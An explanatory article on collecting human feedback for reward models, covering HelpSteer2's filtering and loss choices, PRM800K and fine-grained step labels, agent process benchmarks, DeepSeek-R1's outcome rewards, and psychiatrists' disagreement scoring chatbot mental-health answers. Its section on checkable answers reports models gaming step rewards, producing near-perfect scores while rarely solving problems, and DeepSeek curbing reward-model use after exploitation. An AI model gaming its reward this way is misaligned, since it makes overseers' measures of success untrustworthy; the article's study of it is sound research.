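| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence ratings | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.878 |

Some of the improvement in the ratings was real. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, settled unclear cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. But they also kept only the three most similar labels for each item, then dropped about 10% of prompts because the remaining helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart. In all, they excluded about half the annotations.

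Keeping only the three most similar labels raises measured agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five annotators each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three will choose the same answer, so the three most similar labels will always agree. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer2 because most samples had only three annotators, but the extra annotators went to the samples with the most disagreement.

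In the comparison data used for training, filtering guarantees that all the labels kept for a pair favour the same answer. The researchers again kept the three most similar labels and removed pairs where these were more than 2 points apart. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so labels on opposite sides can pass only if all three are "slightly better" (−1 or 1). Their average is then a third of a point from zero, which rounds to zero, and the researchers left pairs with a zero out of training. The agreement score of 0.878 therefore mostly reflects the filtering. HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 also comes after filtering.

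The filter may still be good for training. Putting back the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best reward model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using all the labels on each pair lowered it to 92.3. OpenAI found in 2020 that discarding labels a single annotator was unsure of made its reward model worse, but NVIDIA discarded pairs on which several annotators disagreed. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that such disagreement can come from differences in taste or from mistakes, and others have since studied why HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed.

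### Three ways to use the strength

Let Δr be the chosen answer's score minus the other's, and let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Developers can ignore the strength, require a margin, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models in 2023, or give stronger preferences more weight, as NVIDIA proposed:

- Ignore it: −log σ(Δr)
- Require a margin: −log σ(Δr − m)
- Weight the example: −m log σ(Δr)

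In the oven example, an annotator has marked the correct answer as much better, so m is 3, and the reward model scores it 1 point ahead. Ignoring the strength of preference gives a loss of −log σ(1), or 0.31. With the margin, the loss is −log σ(1 − 3), or 2.13, because the gap is still 2 points short of the margin. With weighting, the loss is 3 × 0.31, or 0.94. The table also shows each loss's slope, which is how strongly it pushes the gap to widen, and the same figures for when the model scores the wrong answer 3 points ahead.

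| Loss | Right by 1 point: loss | Push | Wrong by 3 points: loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore strength | 0.31 | 0.27 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.88 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight | 0.94 | 0.81 | 9.15 | 2.86 |

With the margin, the loss can have a large gradient with respect to the reward gap even when the model has the order right, but that gradient never exceeds 1 in size. Wang and colleagues think that a high loss on correct predictions can drive the model away from them. With weighting, the gradient is largest for serious mistakes. They also expect weighting to be less affected by labelling errors, since annotators are more likely to pick the wrong answer when the difference is slight.

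Weighting does not fully solve the problem of two answers that differ only by a typo, though. If 97% of annotators pick the clean version, a loss that ignores strength is lowest when the scores differ by ln(0.97 / 0.03), or 3.5 points. Multiplying the loss for each label by the same m doesn't change this, so the best gap is 3.5 whether the annotators all say "slightly" or all say "much". With the margin loss, the best gap is about 4.4 for "slightly" and 6.4 for "much". Only the margin loss builds strength into the scores. Weighting mainly changes which examples the model learns from most, which still matters in practice because NVIDIA trained on the comparisons only once.

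Weighting can also change which response wins. Suppose six people find A slightly better and four find B much better. Without strengths, A wins by ln(6/4), or 0.41 points. With weights, A has a total of 6 and B has 12, so B wins by ln(12/6), or 0.69. Whether a strong minority preference should outweigh a mild majority preference is a value judgment, and a developer who chooses this loss makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing. NVIDIA's filter would remove a pair with such a split, but the same reversal can happen across many similar pairs.

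### Ratings against comparisons on the same answers

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same base, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on the ratings, the comparisons, or both. They trained the models in the last group to predict helpfulness ratings first, then trained them on the comparisons.

| Training labels | RewardBench, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 |
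| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, strength ignored | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness, then comparisons, strength ignored | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness, then comparisons, margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness, then comparisons, weighted | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on comparisons scored about the same, provided that the loss made good use of the strength of preference. Training on ratings and then on comparisons worked best, and extrapolating the change from the ratings model to the combined one raised the score to 94.1. The gain doesn't seem to come from the second round of training alone, because the score stayed at 92.9 when that round used comparisons derived from the old ratings. The new comparisons apparently contained information that the ratings lacked. The labels suggest that this information was about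 preferences between equally rated answers, since annotators consistently preferred one of two answers with equal helpfulness scores 45.5% of the time.

However, the differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a score near 92% has a margin of error of about one point. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so some of the gaps may be luck. The training data differed too, because the comparison models never saw the pairs that averaged to zero, while the rating models trained on both answers from those pairs.

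The choice of loss mattered even less when the researchers trained a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. On Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, the model scored 52.8 when the loss ignored strength of preference, 52.6 when it used strength as a margin and 52.9 when it used strength as a weight. Each score is uncertain by nearly three points.

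Training the reward model on the written reasons didn't help. A model trained to write out a reason before choosing an answer scored 88.1, against 90.0 for a model of the same type trained to give only the choice. The researchers also used the reasons to check what had influenced annotators. Only 1.4% of the reasons mentioned any form of agreement with the user, which the researchers took as a sign that annotators had concentrated on substance. But few people would write that they chose an answer because it flattered the user, and many wouldn't realize that flattery had influenced them.

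In October 2024, NVIDIA's model scored 94.1% on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others. By May 2025, the best models exceeded 95%, and NVIDIA called the benchmark no longer relevant for them. RewardBench also had accidental clues, such as maths problems where the right answer was in a box and the wrong one came after the heading "# Answer". On RM-Bench, a harder test, the same model scored 70.7% overall but only 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing, on pairs where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted. A model trained on HelpSteer3's multilingual comparisons scored 82.4% overall and 80.0% on those pairs.

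### Which form is steadier

Before filtering, NVIDIA's annotators agreed only slightly more on comparisons (weighted kappa 0.489) than on helpfulness ratings (0.465). The gap is wider after filtering, but the filters were not equally strict, because a spread of 2 points covers half of the rating scale (0 to 4) and only a third of the comparison scale (−3 to 3).

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and pairwise comparisons often give different results. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. The preferences implied by the ratings differed from the comparisons on about 60% of 500 pairs.

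Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45.0% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and the two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. For a better baseline, Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half a point given when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% + 45.0% / 2). Majorities and averages should agree more often than single annotators do, so the choice between ratings and comparisons probably makes some difference, but much of the 60% disagreement between the methods looks like ordinary disagreement between people.

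In HelpSteer2, the same annotators scored two responses and stated a preference between them in one sitting. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. This probably overstates how closely the two kinds of label agree, because an annotator who has just given response A a 4 and response B a 2 is unlikely to say they prefer B.

The form of feedback also affected Bansal and colleagues' evaluation. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore see a larger improvement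 than they would if they tested with ratings.

The clearest evidence for comparisons comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts both rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, which would be expected to make the comparison rankings steadier, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. Still, the full benefit required about twelve times as many judgments, and art experts may not behave like the contractors who judge chatbot responses.

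When annotators also rate the strength of their preference, they again have to agree on what the points of a scale mean, which plain comparisons don't require. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators most often chose the middle strength, while the labels from Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the training was the cause, a loss that uses strength would give one vendor's labels more influence for no good reason.

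Another remedy is to make the scale so coarse that there is little to interpret. To reduce ambiguity, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, had experts grade questions about research papers as 0 or 1 on effort, evidence and grounding. Binary labels can't show which of two good questions is better, but annotators don't have to choose between a 3 and a 4.

### Whether to keep weak preferences

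*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested whether people repeat their own choices. Participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, where one answer used the chatbot's memories of them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for those they had rated "slightly better". The researchers then based their reward model only on the "much better" preferences, 291 of the 673 collected.

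This is weak evidence for discarding more than half the data. The 75 judgments came from the same ten people, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, a gap this large would appear about one time in six if strength of preference made no difference. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of those who didn't repeat a choice may have moved to a tie, which is to be expected after a slight preference.

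The figures can even support keeping weak preferences. If each person has a settled preference, each judgment matches it with probability p, and nobody answers with a tie the second time, then two judgments agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under these assumptions, 58.6% agreement implies that p is 71%, and 73.9% implies 85%. Even at 71%, a weak label is much better than a coin toss, and three annotators who shared the same preference and independently gave the same weak label would be right 93% of the time.

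On the same assumptions, 85% of the labels are right, so a perfect reward model would match them 85% of the time, which is higher than 73.9%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents its model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching people's own consistency, but a model could exceed that consistency.

Discarding weak preferences would also remove many pairs in which both answers are good. About 43% of the preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference were slight, which under NVIDIA's guidelines means that both answers are equally correct and differ in clarity, format or taste. Without these pairs, a reward model would be trained mostly on pairs with an obvious loser, but as models improve, it will more often have to compare two good answers. Weighting is a reasonable compromise, since a slight preference still counts, but for a third as much as a strong one. If the retest figures are right, even that may give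 slight preferences too little weight. For combining independent votes on one pair, the best weights are proportional to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a vote is correct. This would give a strong label only about twice the weight of a weak one.

### What only ratings can provide

Scores from a comparison-trained model have an arbitrary zero point, which can even differ from prompt to prompt. Adding a separate number for each prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged:

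r′(prompt, answer) = r(prompt, answer) + f(prompt)

Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so any f cancels out. A score of 5 on one question and 3 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better. The best comparison-trained model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave RewardBench answers scores from about −33 to 3, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

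A model trained on ratings predicts a number on the annotators' scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful. Developers can use it to remove every example below 3 from a training set, whereas a comparison-trained model can only find the best of several answers to the same prompt. Ratings can also give comparisons a fixed scale. Zhao and colleagues took the paintings whose expert ratings agreed as reference points, then placed the others by comparison. With these reference points, two methods of turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.16 points on average, down from 0.28 without them.

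Ratings also cover the case where every answer is bad. In an example from NVIDIA's guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day. Annotators can rate both answers 0 for correctness, and a reward model can learn from those ratings. In a comparison, they mark neither as valid, and NVIDIA excludes those labels, so a model trained on the comparisons learns nothing from this pair.

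## PRM800K and Fine-Grained RLHF: judging steps and sentences instead of whole answers

In the schemes described so far, each label applies to a whole answer. A low score for a ten-sentence answer doesn't show which sentences caused it, so the reward model has to learn that from other examples. In 2023, two projects asked annotators to judge smaller units. OpenAI had them label each step of a mathematics solution, and researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere had them mark the faulty parts of answers to factual questions.

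### One wrong step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, give an example in which a model has to find a class's average test score. Of 30 students, 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The model's solution, shortened here, goes wrong in the second step:

1. The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2.
2. That is the same as 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100.
3. 80 × 21 is 1,680, so the total is 2,500.
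4. 2,500 / 30 is 83.33, so the average is 83.33.

The total should be 2,520 and the average 84. An outcome label covers only the final result, so here it would be "wrong". A reward model can't learn from this example alone whether the error is in the rewriting, the multiplication or the division. A process label covers a single step, so an annotator can approve step 1 and reject step 2.

Process labels become more useful as solutions get longer. For a ten-step solution, an outcome label distinguishes two cases, while the position of the first mistake distinguishes eleven, counting "no mistake". Process labels also help more on hard problems. If nearly every solution to a problem is wrong, labeling another one "wrong" adds very little information, but the location of its first mistake is still informative.

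### PRM800K: labels up to the first mistake

OpenAI's PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers first trained the model to write each step on a new line, so they didn't have to define a step themselves.

Annotators labelled steps positive, neutral or negative. According to the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The full version of the solution above includes a remark that the arithmetic could be done mentally or with a calculator. This is true but makes no progress, so an annotator would probably label it neutral.

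The paper's main text describes neutral more loosely, as a label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones, though under the instructions a misleading step would presumably be negative. The label let the researchers wait until after data collection to decide how to treat doubtful steps. Counting neutral steps as good rather than bad changed the results by at most four problems out of 500.

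Annotators stopped at the first negative step, so in the example they would never label steps 3 and 4, where the arithmetic is right but the numbers are wrong. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to make the comparison with outcome labels fair. Under it, both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and process labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. The rule also keeps the amount of work similar, because when the final answer can't be looked up, an annotator has to find a mistake anyway to know that the solution is wrong.

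In an earlier version of the task, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators labelled several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solutions often got stuck in long series of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress.

To qualify for the main task, annotators had to label 30 test problems and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed more test problems into the main task, removed annotators whose quality fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. Annotators could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

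The researchers deliberately showed labellers mostly wrong solutions. They scored many solutions to each problem with their current reward model, then chose high-scoring ones with the wrong final answer. The reward model must be wrong about at least one step in such a solution, so labelling it is likely to be useful. In the main phase, only 13% of the solutions reached the right answer, although 74% of the labelled steps were correct. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

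### Process labels against outcome labels

A model trained on process labels is called a process reward model. OpenAI's estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step is 95% likely to be right, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step one scores 0.36, so the score slightly favors short solutions.

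In the main test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the researchers checked whether the solution a reward model scored highest had the right final answer. It did 78.2% of the time with the process reward model. A reward model trained on outcome labels did much worse, only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, accuracy was 72.9% with the process reward model, 63.8% with the outcome reward model and 61.3% with the most common answer.

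Lightman and colleagues point out two confounds in this comparison. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the process reward model was trained on the ones deliberately chosen to be difficult. The outcome labels also came from an automatic check of the final answer, which accepts even solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

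Repeating the experiment with human annotators would have cost too much, so the researchers used their large process reward model instead. It labelled the same solutions twice, once step by step and once as a whole. Small reward models trained on the step labels did best at every dataset size, followed by those trained on the whole-solution labels and then those trained on final-answer checks. This comparison removes both confounds, so labels that locate the mistake do seem to help.

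But the simulation compares equal numbers of solutions, not equal costs, and a program can check a final answer for almost nothing. Lightman and colleagues say that a little process labelling performs about as well as a lot of outcome labelling. They used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, which turned out to be a much harder test.

### Fine-Grained RLHF: a unit for each kind of error

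Mathematics solutions come in steps, but most answers don't. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, worked with answers of a few sentences based on Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked the faulty stretches of text and said what was wrong with them. The researchers then assigned each kind of error its own unit:

| Kind of error | Unit | Agreement between two annotators | Weight in training |
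|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 0.3 |
| False, or not supported by the passages | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

Fine-Grained RLHF settled on these units after two annotators had labeled each of 300 answers. The annotators seldom marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. Missing information can't be marked in the text, so it needs a label on the whole answer. About three quarters of the answers were incomplete, so annotators would often agree by chance, and the 85% agreement on completeness corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6.

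Each kind of error has its own reward model. The first two models each give every unit +1 or −1, multiplied by the model's own weight. The third scores the whole answer and is trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

In the cake recipe example, suppose that the passages support everything except B's wrong temperature and that all of the advice is relevant. B's first sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the error, for a total of −0.2. The sentence about fan ovens has a comma, so it earns 0.3 twice, plus 0.5 for being true, for a total of 1.1. The last sentence earns 0.8.

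These rewards add up, so B gets 1.7, while A, whose only sentence is correct, gets 0.8. B would get 2.7 with the right temperature, so the error does lower its score, but every acceptable sentence raises it. Only the relevance reward stops the model from adding more and more true sentences. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the model copied large parts of the passages and its answers became 76% longer.

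### What the detailed labels bought

Annotators compared the model trained with detailed rewards to one trained on overall preferences, using 200 test questions. The first model made fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive statements. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The preference-trained model made fewer factual errors than the model it started from, but more irrelevant or repetitive statements.

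The result for overall quality is weaker. Annotators preferred the model trained with detailed rewards on 61 questions and the other model on 49, with ties on the rest. A gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The evaluation of marked errors used the same form of feedback as the training, which may have favoured the model trained on it, just as comparison-trained models look better when people test them with comparisons.

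For each question, an annotator spent about six minutes, at a cost of about $1.65, either marking and correcting one answer or comparing four answers in six pairs. Detailed labels on one answer were therefore at least as useful as overall preferences among four, for the same money.

Wu and colleagues add that their completeness reward model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, against 57.2% for the overall preference model, and they take this gap as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous. This evidence is less convincing because a program derived the completeness comparisons from the annotators' corrections, and comparisons made by a fixed rule are probably easier to predict than people's choices.

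The best evidence for smaller units is in the same paper's experiment on toxic text, which needed no new annotators. An existing classifier, itself trained on people's judgments, scored how toxic a text was from 0 to 1. One model got a reward at the end, based on the score for the whole text. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused:

reward for sentence j = toxicity before j − toxicity after j

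The per-sentence rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. Apart from a constant, this total equals the single reward for the whole text, so the two models differed mainly in when they received it. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text and to 0.081 with one per sentence. Both models were trained with the same classifier and criterion, but the researchers tuned their training settings separately, and the classifier that supplied the rewards also measured the results.

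### Step labels without annotators

Labeling steps by hand is slow, so researchers looked for ways to automate it. In a common method, a model finishes the solution several times from each step. If at least one attempt reaches the known answer, the step counts as correct.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tried this and concluded that it measures whether the solution can still succeed instead of whether the step is right. In the example about test scores, a capable model continuing from step 2 might fix the error and answer 84, so the faulty step would count as correct.

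They trained the same model on labels from different sources and tested it in two ways. In one test, the model looks for the first wrong step in a solution. It is scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which here combines performance on correct and incorrect solutions. In the other, the reward model picks the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer from best of eight |
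|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another language model's verdict | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Repeated attempts to finish | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was clearly the best at finding errors, with the least data, but it came last when only the final answer was scored. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach the right answer through faulty steps, especially on hard problems. Giving those solutions low scores doesn't improve a reward model's result on a test that checks only the answer. The differences in the last column are too small to support firm conclusions, and the most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, more often than the answers chosen by any of the three reward models. A developer who looked only at that column would have had no reason to pay for human step labels.

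Human labels also lost their lead on the other test. The Qwen team kept only solutions where both automatic methods agreed on the location of the first error, and a reward model of the same size trained on such data reached an F1 of 73.5. Developers therefore no longer need 800,000 human labels to get a good process reward model for mathematics, though the result doesn't show that an automatic label is better than a human one, because PRM800K covers problems from only one dataset.

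### Steps in an agent's run

Much of the recent work on step labels concerns agents, language models that use tools such as search engines or command lines to carry out a task. An agent may email the wrong person or delete a file, and it can't always undo such a step, so it can do harm along the way even when the final result is good.

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Depending on the kind of task, 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 26% to 64% of the steps in failed runs were right.

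The zero matters more here than the neutral label did in PRM800K, because an agent often has to explore, and following a sensible link that turns out to be dead is not a mistake. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a computer-use benchmark, labels actions only by whether they contribute to success. Its annotators found redundant actions much harder to identify reliably than wrong ones, and much less harmful.

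Because agents can also recover from a mistake, Fan and colleagues kept labeling steps after the first one. Every later step that depends on the mistake gets −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Under this rule, steps 3 and 4 of the test-score solution would both get −1, even if their arithmetic is correct.

Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. That is high for such a difficult task, but both annotators could see labels suggested by the same three language models, which may have increased their agreement. Fan and colleagues reply that the final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators weren't simply copying. Under the rule about dependent steps, one decision about where a mistake begins can also determine several labels, so the 8,509 labels represent fewer separate judgments.

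Averaging step labels can mislead too. The smallest model in the study succeeded least often but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks. A reward based on that average would teach an agent to give up. Accuracy can also mislead when errors are rare. In *SeekJudge* (2026), only about 500 of roughly 5,000 labelled steps are wrong, so a judge that called every step correct would be about 90% accurate. The paper therefore measures how well a judge finds the errors.

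Judging how an agent worked seems harder than judging what it achieved. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic judges agreed with people less on process than on outcome in all three settings it tested, and attributes this to process being more subjective. Judging process also takes a lot of time. Even judging only whole runs for *OSReward* (2026) took about 800 hours, with three annotators per run and further checks.

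Some developers now let a model label the steps and have people check a sample. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on agents that analyse data, the model's labels were right in 86 of 100 manual checks. In *PRO-Step* (2026), on agents that search for answers, the researchers agreed with 84% of the model's step labels in 50 runs. These samples are large enough to reveal a labeller that is often wrong but too small to find a mistake it makes only in unusual cases.

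### When a checkable answer is enough

DeepSeek tried step rewards for its reasoning model R1 but gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step or tell whether one is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps. OpenAI defined steps by splitting the text at line breaks, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that such splits often conflict with the natural flow of the reasoning, especially in code.

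DeepSeek also objects that a model trained against step scores will learn to raise the scores without solving the problem. Lightman and colleagues did not test this, but later results support DeepSeek. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce more thinking steps and fewer attempts at a solution when its step rewards were added up. Under another reward calculation, the model put everything into one very long step, and sometimes it wrote only "Thank you." *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect step scores from models that solved fewer than 4% of the problems. A wrong step that looks right can score as high as a correct one, and rewarding every step gives a model many more chances to exploit this.

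DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers, plus a required format. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran tests on code. The model's accuracy on a competition for strong high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Nobody had to find the wrong step in a solution. If a model solves the test-score problem in most of its attempts, the attempts that contain the false rewriting end in 83.33 and receive a lower reward than those that end in 84.

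This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and rewarded each one according to how far it was above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 answers are wrong and equally well formatted, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A process reward model could still give a higher score to the solution that got furthest before its first mistake. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used them.

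Step labels are therefore unnecessary for training when a program can check the result, the model gets it right often enough to learn from, and only the result matters. The steps also matter if, for example, a student wants to learn from the solution or the model deletes someone's file on the way to the result.

Many requests have no final answer to check. DeepSeek used reward models for these, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. The helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety reward covered the reasoning too, because harmful content could appear anywhere in it.

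## Psychiatrists scoring mental health answers, 2026: when trained experts disagree

No program can check whether a chatbot gave a suicidal user good advice, so developers ask experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far experts agree. Three certified psychiatrists scored the same answers, using the same rubric and a shared calibration session. On every criterion, less than a third of the variation in their scores came from differences between the answers.

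### The panel, the rubric and the answers

Expert A treats children and adolescents and had 4 years of clinical experience, expert B treats adults and had 13, and expert C treats both and had 8. All three trained in the United States. The research team wrote 90 prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, heavy drinking and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every prompt, giving 360 answers. The experts didn't know which model had written each answer.

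Each expert scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The rubric describes all five levels of each criterion, and the descriptions stayed on screen during scoring. Before scoring, the experts spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

### What the reliability figures measure

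The main statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It divides the variance of the scores into three parts: differences between answers, differences in how generous the experts are overall, and everything else. The third part includes both scoring mistakes and an expert's particular view of one answer.

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_experts + V_rest)

An ICC of 1 means that scores depend only on the answer. Jafari and colleagues follow a convention in which an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.60 or higher is good. Averaging three experts' scores cuts V_experts and V_rest to a third, so the ICC rises.

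| Criterion | ICC, one expert | ICC, average of three | Mean score: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
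| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By the same formula, the average score for boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which the convention calls excellent.

ICC can be low even when experts give similar scores. On the two harm criteria, the experts' average scores were between 3.9 and 4.8, so most answers were near the top of the scale and differed little from each other, which lowers ICC. Kappa has the same weakness when nearly every item gets the same label.

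The ICC also counts it as disagreement when one expert scores more generously than another, even though generosity doesn't affect which of two answers an expert prefers. A difference in generosity can also make Krippendorff's alpha negative. Suppose one expert gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Their scores for the same answer always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ only half the time, so alpha is about −1 even though neither expert has ranked any answer above another. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that when one expert scored high, the others scored low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it. Most reward models learn from preferences between two answers, and the paper doesn't report how often the experts' preferences would have matched.

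Disagreement was largest on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where scores were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean, and smallest on ADHD, at 0.46. Jafari and colleagues stress the result for suicide because clinicians have clearer safety rules there. The 0.14-point gap is small, even though it is between the highest and lowest of ten categories. The pattern is more striking in the extreme cases, as seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

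### Noise, a poor rubric or different standards

The study can't measure random error because no expert scored the same answer twice. There was probably a fair amount of it, since each expert gave 2,880 scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ChatGPT users repeated only 68% of their choices after three days.

Random error can't explain the scores for boundaries, though, because Experts A and C each had a clear standard and applied it consistently. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and said in the interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. For Expert A, it was enough that an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

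The experts also described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. C stressed that advice suitable for one culture might be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't remove it.

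The rubric explains more of the disagreement than the researchers acknowledge. For boundaries, level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor, prescribes nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither level. An expert will give it a 2 or a 4 depending on whether they focus on the missing disclaimer or the referral.

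Designers could replace this scale with separate yes-or-no questions about whether the answer says it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses, and whether it refers the user to a professional. The experts would probably agree on most of these. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot must say it is an AI, but the developer could then decide that openly as policy. OpenAI's HealthBench works similarly, grading health answers against short criteria written for each prompt.

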